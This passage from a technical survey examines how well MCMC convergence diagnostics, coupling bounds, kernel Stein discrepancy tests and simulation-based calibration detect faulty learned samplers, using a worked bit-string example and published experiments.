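Even the repaired statistics can miss a fault that all the chains share. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools, discarded the first half of each and kept every 200th draw of the rest. All four had the same trouble entering a narrow region of the target. R-hat and ESS showed no problem, yet the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the estimate given by a better formulation of the model. Rank plots and algorithm-specific warnings did reveal the fault.

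### Why a faulty learned sampler passes

The formulas for R-hat and ESS don't contain R(x). In MCMC, the acceptance step makes the chain converge to the target π, so the diagnostics are only needed to check whether it has converged. A learned sampler has no acceptance step. Its draws are independent samples from q from the start, whether or not q resembles π.

Four runs of 1,000 independent draws from sampler B agree because each run visits both modes about equally often. R-hat typically differs from 1 by less than 0.001, and the ESS is about 4,000, ten times the recommended minimum. Four runs of sampler C agree just as well because none of them visits the second mode. More draws bring R-hat even closer to 1.

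Comparing separately trained copies of a sampler is more informative, because training can go wrong differently each time. If three copies were correct and the fourth were sampler C, R-hat for the number of ones would be about 1.07, well above the limit. If all four had lost the second mode, which is plausible when they share an architecture and a training method, R-hat would again be 1. Agreement between copies is therefore only weak evidence that any of them is right, although disagreement proves that at least one is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence for fast MCMC methods that skip the acceptance step, because their chains settle on a slightly wrong distribution. The Stein discrepancies of the next section can detect that bias.

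### Learned samplers inside chains, and chains as a reference

The diagnostics do become relevant when a learned sampler supplies the proposals for a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Each candidate x′ is then a fresh draw from q, and the chain accepts it with probability

min(1, w(x′)/w(x)), where w(x) = R(x)/q(x).

This requires computing q(x). If many paths lead to each object, the chain can run on whole trajectories instead. R(x) times the backward probabilities then replaces R(x), and the product of the forward probabilities replaces q(x). Either way, the acceptance step corrects the sampler's errors, as long as q gives some probability to everything the target does.

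Sampler B is a good proposal even though its own samples give wrong answers. Its w is twice as high in the first mode as in the second, so the chain accepts every candidate except those that would move it from the first mode to the second, and it accepts half of those. The first draw comes from B, so its TV from the target is 1/6. Each step divides this by four, which gives 1/24 after one step. For estimating the weights of the modes, the ESS is 60% of the number of steps.

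These diagnostics still don't detect that sampler C misses the second mode. Because w is practically constant among the strings C produces, the chain accepts every candidate, all the runs agree, and the ESS equals the number of steps. A string with 27 or more ones, typical of the second mode, would turn up less than once in 10^24 draws. The tester can expose the fault by starting one chain at the string of thirty ones. That string's w is so large that the chain accepts a candidate from C with probability 2·10⁻³⁰ and effectively never moves, so R-hat rises to about 9. But the tester must already know a string in the missing mode to do this.

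Long MCMC runs can also supply a reference sample to compare with a learned sampler, and R-hat and ESS help show how far to trust that reference. With an ESS of 400, the reference estimates the weight of the second mode with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the 16.7-point error in sampler B, but not an error of 2 points. A reference from chains that haven't converged is worse than no reference, because it can make a bad sampler look right and a correct one look wrong. This would happen if bit-flipping chains from random starts divided evenly between the modes, since their pooled draws would match sampler B almost perfectly. The R-hat of 8.4 would show that these chains hadn't converged.

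### Objects without coordinates

R-hat is computed from numbers, so the tester can choose a numerical summary for objects such as molecules, graphs and trees, but the result depends on that choice. For bit-flipping chains stuck in different modes, R-hat is 8.4 when the summary is the number of ones. When the summary is log R(x), R-hat is only 1.005 by the original formula and 1.016 after rank-normalization, which is barely over the limit. It would be 1.00 if the modes had equal height.

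Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees face this problem routinely. Their software records the log-likelihood at each step and computes its ESS. However, *How trustworthy is your tree?* (Magee, Karcher and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical and empirical work in which the log-likelihood mixed well but the tree did not. The standard remedy is to break each tree into splits. A split is the division of the species into two groups produced by cutting an internal branch, and a fully resolved unrooted tree with n species has n − 3 of them. A split's frequency among the sampled trees estimates the probability of that evolutionary grouping. Biologists calculate the standard deviation of each split's frequency across runs and average over the splits, and a high average means that the runs disagree.

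Split frequencies show whether runs agree, but not how many independent trees each run is worth. One approach codes each split as 1 or 0 and calculates an ordinary ESS for it, which yields many numbers and ignores the dependence between splits of the same tree. Magee and colleagues instead sought a single ESS for the whole tree. One of their versions uses the number of splits found in one tree but not the other as a distance, and replaces the correlation at lag t by

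ρ_t ≈ 1 − (mean squared distance between trees t steps apart) / (2 × the variance of the trees),

where the variance is the mean squared distance from a central tree. The same formula would work for any objects with a suitable distance.

To check such measures, Magee and colleagues needed a target from which they could draw exactly, so they took tree frequencies from earlier MCMC runs on real data and treated these as the true distribution. They ran many chains on it, measured how much the estimates varied between chains, and compared this with the variation among sets of independent trees, each set containing as many trees as the calculated ESS. Three measures proved useful in practice. On six datasets of frogs and geckos from Madagascar, however, some pairs of runs gave distinctly different split probabilities even after allowing for the error that the ESS implied. Magee and colleagues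 conclude that multiple chains are always necessary. Their field has no settled minimum ESS. A popular program flags values below 200, while other researchers argue for 625.

A classifier can replace the hand-picked summary. Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R∗*, train one on 70% of the draws to predict which chain each draw came from, and test it on the rest. Their statistic R∗ is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of random guessing, so it is about 1 when the chains are indistinguishable. In one test, four chains drew pairs of numbers. The two numbers were independent in three chains and had a correlation of 0.9 in the fourth. Each number on its own had the same distribution in all four chains, so R-hat was below 1.001 and the ESS was above 7,000. But the average R∗ was 1.14 with one type of classifier and 1.27 with another.

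R∗ is slow to compute for models with thousands of parameters, and keeping only some of the draws to save time can discard evidence that the chains differ. Lambert and Vehtari tried it on discrete targets with just 4 and 20 states, which is little evidence of how well it works on molecules or graphs. Runs of B or C would pass this test too, because R∗ also compares runs only with one another. R∗ can test a learned sampler if one "chain" consists of the sampler's draws and the other is a trustworthy reference sample of the same size. The best possible classifier then gives R∗ = 1 + TV, which is 1.17 for B and 1.33 for C. A weaker classifier gives a lower value, so R∗ − 1 is a lower bound on TV, apart from sampling error.

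### Upper bounds from coupled chains

R-hat and ESS don't measure the distance to the target. *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti, 2019) bounds it from above by running chains in pairs. Both chains start from the same distribution and follow the same rules, but the first runs for L steps before the second starts. From then on, they share random numbers in a way that preserves the behavior of each chain but lets them land on exactly the same object, after which they stay together. With Metropolis–Hastings, for example, the two proposals coincide as often as their distributions allow, and one random number decides both acceptances.

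Let τ be the step of the first chain at which they meet, and π_t the distribution of a single chain after t steps. Then

TV(π_t, π) ≤ the average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof compares the chain at times t, t + L, t + 2L and so on, whose distributions approach π. The TV between two consecutive distributions in this series is at most the probability that the paired chains still differ at that point. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of comparisons made before the chains meet, which is the right-hand side. A larger L means fewer terms and a tighter bound, at a higher cost per pair.

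Biswas and colleagues applied this to an Ising model with 32 × 32 spins, about 10^308 states, at an interaction strength of 0.46, where neighboring spins are strongly correlated. They compared two algorithms. For the first, which updated single spins, they ran 500 pairs of chains with a lag of a million steps. The second, parallel tempering, ran 12 chains at interaction strengths from 0.3 to 0.46 and occasionally swapped their states, with a lag of 20,000 steps. The bound for single-spin updates stayed on a plateau, a sign that the chains had difficulty moving between modes, while the bound for parallel tempering fell much faster. Craiu and Meng (2020), in *Double Happiness*, derived a tighter bound and tried it on the same model, but the improvement was visible only where both bounds exceeded 1 and were therefore uninformative.

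Each type of sampled object needs its own method for making chains meet. In *Lagged couplings diagnose Markov chain Monte Carlo phylogenetic inference*, Kelly, Ryder and Clarté (2021) built one for evolutionary trees with up to 200 species. A proposal can rarely make the same change to two different trees, so the proposals first have to make the trees gradually more alike. The resulting bound on total variation (TV) distance covers the tree, its dates and all other parameters at once, and TV requires no measure of distance between trees.

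The inequality is a theorem, but the tester has to estimate its right-hand side from a finite number of pairs, and a lost mode can make that estimate inaccurate. Biswas and colleagues showed this with a target that had two equal modes, at −4 and 4, and chains that started near 10. With a lag of 1, the two chains in each of the first 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer mode, which made convergence look fast. With 5,000 pairs, a few included a chain that crossed to the other mode before the two chains met, and the estimated bound was very different. With a lag of 18,000, the estimates agreed regardless of the number of pairs.

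For a learned sampler, one could start the chains from its draws. With most couplings the chains can't meet before step L + 1, so the bound at t = 0 is at least 1 and is useless for the sampler itself. It is informative only about the sampler followed by some MCMC steps. Biswas and colleagues give an exception for chains with independent proposals. They derived it for sequential Monte Carlo, a method that uses a weighted population of draws, but with a population of one it applies to a learned sampler with known q(x). For a lag of 1, it is

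TV(q, π) ≤ the average of (1 − α(x))/α(x) over draws x from the sampler,

where α(x) is the probability that a chain at x accepts the next candidate. For sampler B, α is 3/4 in the first mode and 1 in the second. The terms are 1/3 and 0, and their average is 1/6, exactly the true TV. For C, the exact average is about 0.39, a valid bound on the true 1/3. But nearly all of it comes from strings with 24 or more ones, which C produces less than once in 10^19 draws. Any estimate that a tester could afford would be about 0.

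### The hardness of diagnosing convergence

A better statistic won't remove this difficulty in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) studied an easier version of the problem. The tester receives the chain's full transition rule as a logic circuit, the starting state, and a guarantee that the chain converges by some known later time. It only has to distinguish a chain whose TV from its target is clearly below 1/4 at time t from one whose TV is still clearly above 1/4 at a multiple of t.

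Deciding whether a Markov chain has converged from a given starting state is provably hard for a class called statistical zero knowledge, even when the chain is guaranteed to converge eventually within a manageable time. This class contains problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. If the chain has to converge from every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Without the guarantee, it is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These results apply to every possible diagnostic.

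The first result is closely related to the problem of deciding whether two circuits that turn random bits into objects have output distributions that are close or far apart. Sahai and Vadhan had shown that this problem is also hard for statistical zero knowledge. A learned sampler is such a circuit. If some problems in this class have no efficient algorithm, as is commonly believed, then no efficient test works in every case, even for a tester who has the learned sampler's full program and an exact sampler for the target. The theorems concern worst cases, so they don't rule out an efficient test that uses some property of a particular target.

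## Kernel Stein discrepancies: testing with local ratios of the target

R-hat and the other convergence diagnostics only compare runs with one another, so a learned sampler can pass them while sampling from the wrong distribution. A kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) compares the samples with the target. It uses R only through ratios or gradients, in which Z cancels. Because it needs only draws from the sampler, a tester can apply it to a GFlowNet in which many paths lead to each object and q(x) is hard to calculate.

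### Functions with a known mean

One way to test a sampler is to choose a function of the objects, such as the number of ones in a string, and compare its average over the samples with its mean under the target. Usually, though, the tester doesn't know that mean. In 1972 the statistician Charles Stein published a method that avoids this problem, which he had devised to measure how quickly sums of random variables approach a normal distribution. He transformed functions so that their mean under the target had to be zero. Statisticians call such a transformation a Stein operator. The tester then only has to check whether the transformed function's average over the samples is close to zero.

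For the standard normal distribution, Stein's operator turns a function f(x) into f′(x) − x·f(x). If f(x) = x, the result is 1 − x², whose mean is zero because the variance is 1. Samples with a variance of 4 would average −3 instead. For any smooth density on the real numbers, the corresponding operator is

f′(x) + f(x)·(log π)′(x).

Since log π(x) = log R(x) − log Z and log Z is a constant, the derivative doesn't depend on Z.

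Gorham and Mackey turned this idea into a measure of sample quality in 2015. In their monograph on Stein's method, Liu and colleagues use it to tune the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, a fast MCMC method that skips the acceptance step. The algorithm follows the gradient of log π in small noisy steps. If the steps are too small, it explores too little of the target, and if they are too large, it settles on the wrong distribution. In an example with 1,000 steps, the KSD was lowest at a step size of about 0.01. The errors in the estimated means and variances were also smallest there, but calculating those errors requires knowing the true values.

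### An operator for discrete objects

Molecules and strings have no gradients, so the discrete version compares each object with its neighbours. The tester decides which objects count as neighbours. For bit strings, they might be the strings that differ in one bit. The operator A then turns f into

(A f)(x) = the sum, over all neighbours y of x, of g(π(y)/π(x)) · (f(y) − f(x)),

where g is a positive function with g(t) = t·g(1/t) for every t > 0. Two common choices are √t and t/(1 + t). The tester can calculate everything in the formula, because π(y)/π(x) = R(y)/R(x).

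The condition on g makes the mean of A f under the target zero. It implies that c(x,y) = π(x)·g(π(y)/π(x)) is symmetric in x and y. For g(t) = t/(1 + t), c(x,y) is π(x)π(y)/(π(x) + π(y)). Each pair of neighbours contributes two terms to the mean, c(x,y)·(f(y) − f(x)) and c(x,y)·(f(x) − f(y)), which cancel.

The formula also describes a random process that jumps from x to each neighbour y at rate g(π(y)/π(x)). In this process, (A f)(x) is the average rate at which f changes when the process is at x. The process leaves the target distribution unchanged, so if the samples already follow the target, running it won't change the average of any function.

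In the worked example, let f be the number of ones, k, and let g(t) = t/(1 + t). Near the first mode, switching a bit on divides the score by 10 and switching one off multiplies it by 10, so g is 1/11 or 10/11. A string has 30 − k bits to switch on and k to switch off, which gives

(A f)(x) = (30 − k)/11 − 10k/11 = 30/11 − k.

Strings in the first mode have 30/11 ones on average, so A f has mean zero there. Near the second mode, A f is 300/11 − k, which also has mean zero. The variant of sampler C with a bit probability of 0.0971, whose mean reward matched the target's, fails this test. Its strings have 2.91 ones on average instead of 2.73, so A f averages −0.19. With 1,000 draws, that is more than three standard errors from zero.

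Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, give two requirements for the neighbours. If y is a neighbour of x, then x must be a neighbour of y, and a chain of neighbours must connect any two objects. If we instead counted two strings as neighbours when they differed in exactly two bits, no chain would link strings with an even number of ones to strings with an odd number, and a sampler that never produced strings with an odd number of ones could pass every test of this kind. Objects with a score of zero can also break the chains, so the theory assumes that every object has a positive score.

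### From one function to a test

A single function f detects only the faults that change the average of A f, so the KSD takes the largest such average over a family of functions. The tester defines the family by choosing a kernel K(x,x′), which measures how similar two objects are. One option for strings is exp(−d), where d is the fraction of positions at which the two strings differ. Each function in the family is a weighted sum of similarities to particular objects, with a limit on its size.

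Finding the largest average sounds like a hard search, but it has an exact solution. The squared KSD is the mean, over two independent draws x and x′ from the sampler, of the Stein kernel

h(x,x′) = the sum, over neighbours y of x and y′ of x′, of g(π(y)/π(x)) · g(π(y′)/π(x′)) · [K(y,y′) − K(y,x′) − K(x,y′) + K(x,x′)].

Applying the Stein operator to both arguments of K gives the function h. With n samples, the unbiased estimate of the squared KSD is the average of h(x_i,x_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

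On a finite space, if the neighbours connect all the objects and the kernel is strictly positive definite, the KSD is zero only when the sampler is correct. Strict positive definiteness makes the family rich enough to express any function. The kernel that equals 1 for identical objects and 0 otherwise meets this condition, but it is useless on a large space, because two draws are hardly ever identical or even close, so h is zero for nearly every pair. A practical kernel has to be nonzero for objects that are only partly alike.

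The tester also needs to know how large the estimate could be by chance. The estimate's distribution under a correct sampler depends on the target and has no usable formula, so testers simulate it with a wild bootstrap. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the tester gives each sample a random sign e_i of +1 or −1, averages e_i·e_j·h(x_i,x_j), and repeats this many times with new signs. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the value that 95% of the results fall below. If the sampler is correct, h averages zero and the random signs don't change the typical size of the estimate. A fault gives h a positive average, which remains in the real estimate but averages out in the versions with random signs.

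The threshold is accurate only for large n, and Baum and colleagues warn that it may not suit small samples. Their alternative, the parametric bootstrap, calculates the estimate on repeated sets of fresh samples from the target, which someone testing a learned sampler can seldom draw.

### Experiments on discrete targets

Statisticians developed these tests to check whether a model fits data. Here, the model is the unnormalized target and the data are the sampler's draws. The usual alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between two sets of samples, so it requires samples from the target.

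Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy*, introduced a KSD for discrete spaces. Their operator is slightly different. For bit strings, each neighbour y contributes f(y) − (π(y)/π(x))·f(x), which also has a mean of zero under the target. They tested three kinds of target:

- an Ising model with 100 spins on a 10 × 10 grid, with samples from the same model at a different temperature;
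- a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that defines a distribution, with 50 visible and 25 hidden units, and samples from a copy with noise in its weights;
- a distribution over social networks with 20 people, whose score depends on the numbers of links, triangles and pairs of links that share a person, with samples that gave those pairs a different weight.

Yang and colleagues ran 500 trials for each setting, and in about half of them the samples came from the correct distribution. Both tests kept false alarms at or below about 5%, and the KSD missed fewer faults than MMD in most settings. MMD did better on the networks when the weight on pairs of links was slightly too high. They suspect that the extra weight subtly changes the network's overall structure, while their operator is better at detecting local differences.

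Baum and colleagues extended the method to sequences of varying length, in which neighbours arise by inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol. In one experiment, the target was a random walk around a circle of eight symbols that moved one step left or right each time and ended with probability 1/20. In the samples, the walk sometimes stayed in place, but only at one of the eight symbols and in at most 1 of 32 steps on average. With 30 samples, the KSD detected this fault more often than MMD, which had 100 samples from the target. It also detected the fault more often than a likelihood-ratio test that fitted a Markov chain to the data, but less often than one that was given the true alternative. The KSD has an advantage over MMD because it uses the target's ratios for every possible edit of each sequence, while MMD only compares samples.

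Power, the probability of detecting a fault, depended heavily on which edits counted. The table shows how often the tests, using a kernel that counts shared subsequences, rejected the samples in six of the 12 artificial scenarios.

| Fault (number of samples) | KSD, edits at the last position | KSD, edits at the last 5 positions | KSD, edits anywhere | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk sometimes pauses (30 short) | 43.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 61.8% |
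| Different second-order Markov chain (8 long) | 4.0% | 28.2% | 90.7% | 67.0% |
| Different second-order Markov chain (8 short) | 6.5% | 22.5% | 47.7% | 12.5% |
| Random walk with the wrong memory (8 long) | 22.0% | 48.7% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Markov chain in place of independent bits (30) | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Wrong distribution of lengths (30) | 3.3% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 69.0% |

The last two rows show failures with different causes. In the fifth scenario, the test failed because the subsequence kernel isn't rich enough to guarantee a positive KSD for every wrong distribution. Using a kernel that compares sequences position by position, and allowing replacements anywhere, raised the rejection rate to 81.5%. But that kernel did worse than the subsequence kernel on average across the scenarios, so neither kernel is a safe default.

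The sixth scenario is more worrying because the samples averaged 20 symbols and the target averages 8, an error that is obvious from the lengths. The KSD measures only the effects of single edits. Adding one symbol multiplies the probability of the length by 7/8 under the target and by 19/20 under the sampler. These factors differ by less than 9%, but many such small differences accumulate into a large error in length. The subsequence kernel also corrects for length, which makes the error even harder to detect. Baum and colleagues recommend testing the lengths separately if they matter.

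These figures come from the parametric bootstrap, so a tester who has to use the wild bootstrap may see somewhat different rates. Baum and colleagues used the wild bootstrap in one experiment with the language model GPT-2. The target was GPT-2's distribution over questions that begin "How are" and end within five further tokens. GPT-2 gives the probability of any text, but restricting it to questions introduces an unknown constant. Some of the 50 samples came from the prompt "Where is" instead. The neighbours of each sample were limited to edits of the token before the question mark, with 16 likely tokens as candidates. The KSD detected the mixture more often than MMD did, and allowing insertions and deletions as well as replacements helped when the share of samples from the wrong prompt was small.

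Even the larger set of edits may not have connected all the questions. Getting from "Where is my pigeon?" to "Where is the cat?" by single edits before the question mark requires passing through "Where is my?" and "Where is the?", which the model may never produce. Language models often restrict each token to a short list of candidates, as this one did, so a tester can't assume the connectivity requirement holds.

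### Blindness to mode weights

For any sampler q, the definition of c(x,y) gives

the mean of A f under q = the sum, over all pairs of neighbours x and y, of c(x,y) · (q(x)/π(x) − q(y)/π(y)) · (f(y) − f(x)).

A pair contributes only if q/π changes between its two members. For sampler B, q/π is 3/4 throughout the first mode and 3/2 throughout the second. For sampler C, it is 3/2 in the first mode and nearly zero in the second. For both samplers, q/π changes mainly among strings with about 15 ones, where c is tiny. The next table gives the factor by which a string's probability changes when one more bit becomes a one.

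| Number of ones | Target | Sampler B | Sampler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 13 to 14 | 0.1005 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 14 to 15 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.100 |
| 15 to 16 | 3.40 | 5.05 | 0.100 |
| 16 to 17 | 9.81 | 9.90 | 0.100 |
| 27 to 28 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.100 |

Each sampler produces a string with exactly 15 ones about once in 10^8 draws. Sampler C also has the wrong ratios for strings with more ones, but it produces those even more rarely.

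If f is again the number of ones, A f has a mean of −9·10^−8 under B and 1.7·10^−7 under C, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 across single draws. Detecting either fault would take on the order of 10^14 draws. A tester who knew where the faults were could set f to 1 for strings with at least 16 ones and 0 otherwise, but would still need hundreds of millions of draws. With a few thousand draws, a KSD test would accept B and C about as often as it accepts a correct sampler.

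The KSD can also rank samplers in the wrong order. For example, a sampler could give the two modes their correct weights but use bit probabilities of 0.0971 and 0.9029 instead of 1/11 and 10/11. Its total variation distance (TV) from the target would be about 0.05. The KSD would rank it below C, whose TV is seven times as large.

Statisticians call this problem blindness to mode weights, or mode proportions. The detailed evidence comes from real-valued data. In *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) used a target with two equally weighted normal distributions and drew 1,000 samples from only one of them, missing the other mode as sampler C does. Once the centers were six or more standard deviations apart, the KSD test rejected these samples in about 5% of 100 repetitions, the same rate as for correct samples.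 They also proved that, as the distance Δ between the modes increases, the test does no better than chance unless the number of samples grows at least as fast as e^(Δ²/64). The rejection rate also stayed near 5% when the samples came from both modes in the wrong proportions, as with sampler B, however wrong the proportions were.

The KSD of these samplers is positive but too small to measure, which is consistent with the theorem that the KSD is zero only for a correct sampler. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar case, in which the KSD must eventually detect the error from isolated modes but needs a large sample. The paper also shows that the standard kernel can miss a different rare fault. Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues added one outlier to samples from a five-dimensional normal distribution and moved it farther out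 as the sample grew. The outlier kept the second moments wrong at every sample size, yet the KSD fell towards zero. A kernel that grows with distance from the center corrected this.

The KSD's insensitivity to mode weights is easier to see when it is used to choose samples rather than to test them. Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, studied an algorithm that builds a small subset of MCMC samples by repeatedly adding the sample that gives the lowest KSD. They gave it 3,000 exact draws from a target with 20% of its probability in one mode and 80% in the other. On average, 53% of the 300 draws it selected were in the smaller mode. They proved that if the two modes are far apart and the selected points fit each mode about equally well, the lowest KSD occurs near a half-and-half split, whatever the correct weights are.

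They also found that very small samples can get a low KSD even when they match the target poorly. The gradient of log π is zero at the low point between two modes as well as at the peaks, so a few points placed between the modes can get a lower KSD than genuine draws from the target. This happens with the estimate that pairs each sample with itself. The unbiased estimate omits these pairs.

### Can the blindness be repaired?

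Liu, Duncan and Gandy perturb the samples before testing them. Their method first runs an optimizer from many starting points to locate the target's modes. It then proposes moving each sample from one mode to the corresponding point near another, and accepts or rejects the move with a Metropolis–Hastings-type rule. This step leaves the target distribution unchanged, so it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. Samples with the wrong mode weights end up with the wrong distribution inside the modes, which the KSD can detect.

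The jumps have to be slightly inaccurate, because jumps that carry each mode exactly onto the other change only the mode weights, and the KSD cannot detect that change. Liu, Duncan and Gandy therefore try 51 jump lengths, from half to one and a half times the distance between the modes. One version of their test combines the results, and another uses part of the data to choose the best length.

Both versions detected wrong weights almost every time with two normal distributions. A harder example was to infer the positions of four sensors from noisy measurements of the distances between them. The samples came from an MCMC method with a poorly chosen setting and clearly missed some modes. In ten repetitions, the version that chose the best jump length rejected the samples eight times, while the ordinary KSD test and the version that combined all the lengths never did. Both versions also fail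 if the optimizer doesn't find the missing mode, and finding modes in high dimensions is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

The idea also works in the worked example if we propose to flip every bit except the first. Flipping all 30 bits doesn't help because it maps one mode exactly onto the other. From the first mode, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the new move for every string that begins with a one and for 5% of the rest. If the sampler is correct, strings arriving from the second mode replace those that leave. Sampler C has no strings in the second mode, so after this step none of the strings remaining in the first mode begins with a one, when 1 in 11 should. If f is the value of the first bit, A f now averages 0.11 for C and −0.06 for B, and a few hundred draws are enough to detect either fault.

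Changing the neighbours is simpler. Suppose we also count the string with all its bits flipped as a neighbour, and let f be 1 for strings with more than 15 ones and 0 otherwise. In the first mode, the flipped string has half the score, so A f is g(1/2) = 1/3. In the second mode it has twice the score, and A f is −g(2) = −2/3. The mean is

(2/3)·(1/3) − (1/3)·(2/3) = 0 for the target, −1/6 for B and 1/3 for C.

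In absolute value, these equal the TV errors of the two samplers. Exact jumps work well here because the extra neighbour gives the test a ratio of target probabilities between the modes, which single-bit edits never provide.

Both methods depend on knowing a map that takes good strings in one mode to good strings in the other. The symmetry of the example provides one, but a set of molecules usually doesn't. Swapping a large part of a promising molecule at random will mostly produce a bad one, whose ratio is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the test. On real discrete spaces, then, the repairs should work best when the tester already understands how the modes are related. (The section on small sets of objects covers tests that compare distant objects using the sampler's own probabilities.)

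Other repairs change the discrepancy instead of the samples. Bénard and colleagues subtract a multiple of the average log R from the squared KSD, which favors samples from modes where R is higher. With this change, the share of their algorithm's selected points in the mode that should have had 20% fell from 53% to 11%, which is closer but an overcorrection. They proved that some multiple gives the correct weights if the average log-probability differs between the modes, but the tester has no available way to determine which multiple that is. They use 1/m for m selected points, partly because larger values can make a cluster of points at a single peak look better than true samples.

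This formula would be a poor test on discrete objects, although it would be easy to use there because it needs no gradients beyond those in the KSD. In the worked example, the average log R is −5.82 for a correct sampler, −5.93 for B and −5.59 for C. All three have a KSD of practically zero, so the extra term determines the ranking and puts C first, ahead of the correct sampler.

Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang (2025), in *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference*, multiply the gradient-based Stein operator by a weight that is inversely related to |log π(x)|, to give regions of low probability more influence. They use the resulting discrepancy to fit model parameters and report that it is much more sensitive to modes than the ordinary KSD. The published formula has two problems as a test of samplers. Integration by parts leaves a term containing the gradient of the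 weight, so in general the weighted operator has mean zero under the target only if the weight is constant, and a correct sampler could fail the test. The weight also changes when R replaces π, so it depends on Z. The formula as printed therefore doesn't support the paper's claims that the mean is zero under its conditions and that Z cancels.

A discrete test could avoid both problems by giving each pair of neighbours a symmetric weight that depends only on ratios of R. This would keep the mean under the target at zero. But the test would still be blind to wrong proportions between modes, because q/π would not change between neighbours inside a mode, and a difference of zero stays zero under any weight.

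### The cost of the test

Most of the computation in a KSD test goes into evaluating R and the kernel K. With n samples and d neighbours each, the test evaluates R at every sample and every neighbour, which takes n(d + 1) evaluations, and K at every pair of these points, which takes about n²(d + 1)²/2. The bootstrap adds little by comparison because it only reuses the stored values of h.

The table shows the cost for 1,000 samples.

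| Objects and neighbours | Neighbours per object | Evaluations of R | Evaluations of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bit strings, one bit flipped | 30 | 31,000 | 480 million |
| Proteins of 20 amino acids, any replacement | 380 | 381,000 | 73 billion |
| The same proteins, two replacements per position | 40 | 41,000 | 840 million |

Simple kernels are fast to compute, so evaluating R may take more of the time. If each evaluation takes a second, the three tests need about 9 hours, 4.4 days and 11 hours of computing. Some targets, such as Ising models, are much faster. Flipping one spin changes only the terms for that spin and its neighbours on the grid, so the ratio R(y)/R(x) takes a few operations even when the grid is large. A neural network usually has to score each neighbouring state from scratch. If R requires a laboratory measurement, the test is practical only when someone has already measured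 the neighbouring states.

Using fewer neighbours reduces both kinds of computation. Baum and colleagues found that power did not differ notably whether each symbol could change to any other or only to those nearby in a circular alphabet. The position of the edits affected power much more, as the results for edits at the last position showed. This suggests allowing edits throughout the sequence but only a few replacements at each position, as in the last row of the table. However, the evidence comes from artificial Markov chains, and the replacements must still make every symbol reachable from every other. For text the reduction is essential, since a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 5 million neighbours by replacement alone. The GPT-2 experiment used about 30 neighbours per question.

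A second approach avoids comparing all pairs of samples. The tester chooses a few functions, such as the similarities to ten particular objects, and averages A f for each. For 1,000 strings of 30 bits, this reduces the evaluations of K from 480 million to 310,000. The number of evaluations of R stays at 31,000, so the approach saves little time when evaluating R takes most of it. Some methods choose the functions at random, and others use part of the data to find functions that are likely to expose a fault.

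Using only a few functions takes less computation but may miss a fault that the full family would detect. Liu, Duncan and Gandy included a test of this kind for real-valued data in their experiments. In the sensor example, with an MCMC setting that gave poor samples of another sort, it rejected the samples in seven of ten repetitions, while the ordinary KSD test rejected them in all ten. Ten repetitions are too few to measure the loss of power. On the targets with separated modes, both tests failed to detect the faults.

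For Bayesian targets, R may be a product of thousands of factors, one for each data point. A stochastic Stein discrepancy uses a random subset of these factors instead of the full product. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which such a discrepancy, for real-valued targets, still detects with probability 1 that a sequence of samples isn't approaching the target. This guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples, so the discrepancy can miss a lost mode in a sample of ordinary size.

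## Simulated data with known answers: simulation-based calibration

Kernel Stein discrepancies miss wrong mode weights. A modest number of exact draws from the target would reveal this error, but testers rarely have them. If they can simulate data for a Bayesian problem, though, each simulated dataset comes with one exact draw from its own posterior. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses these draws to test the sampler.

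### Why the true value is an exact draw

In a Bayesian problem, the target is the posterior p(x|y), the probability of an object x given data y. Its score R(x) is the prior p(x) times the likelihood p(y|x), and Z is p(y), the overall probability of the data.

Suppose the tester draws x* from the prior and then simulates y from x*. The probability of this pair is

p(x*)·p(y|x*) = p(y)·p(x*|y).

The right-hand side describes the opposite order, in which y comes first and x* is a draw from the posterior given y. Both orders produce every pair equally often, so once y is fixed, x* is an exact draw from its posterior. The tester gets this draw without calculating Z. (The next section uses the same draw to bound Z.)

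Each dataset supplies only one exact draw. Getting a second would require simulating until exactly the same data appeared again, which is infeasible for realistic data. SBC therefore uses many datasets, with one exact draw from each.

### Ranks and their histograms

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the following procedure:

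1. Draw x* from the prior.
2. Simulate data y from x*.
3. Run the sampler on y to get M independent draws.
4. Choose a test quantity f, which assigns a number to each object, and count the draws whose f is lower than f(x*). This count is the rank of x*, from 0 to M.
5. Repeat for N datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

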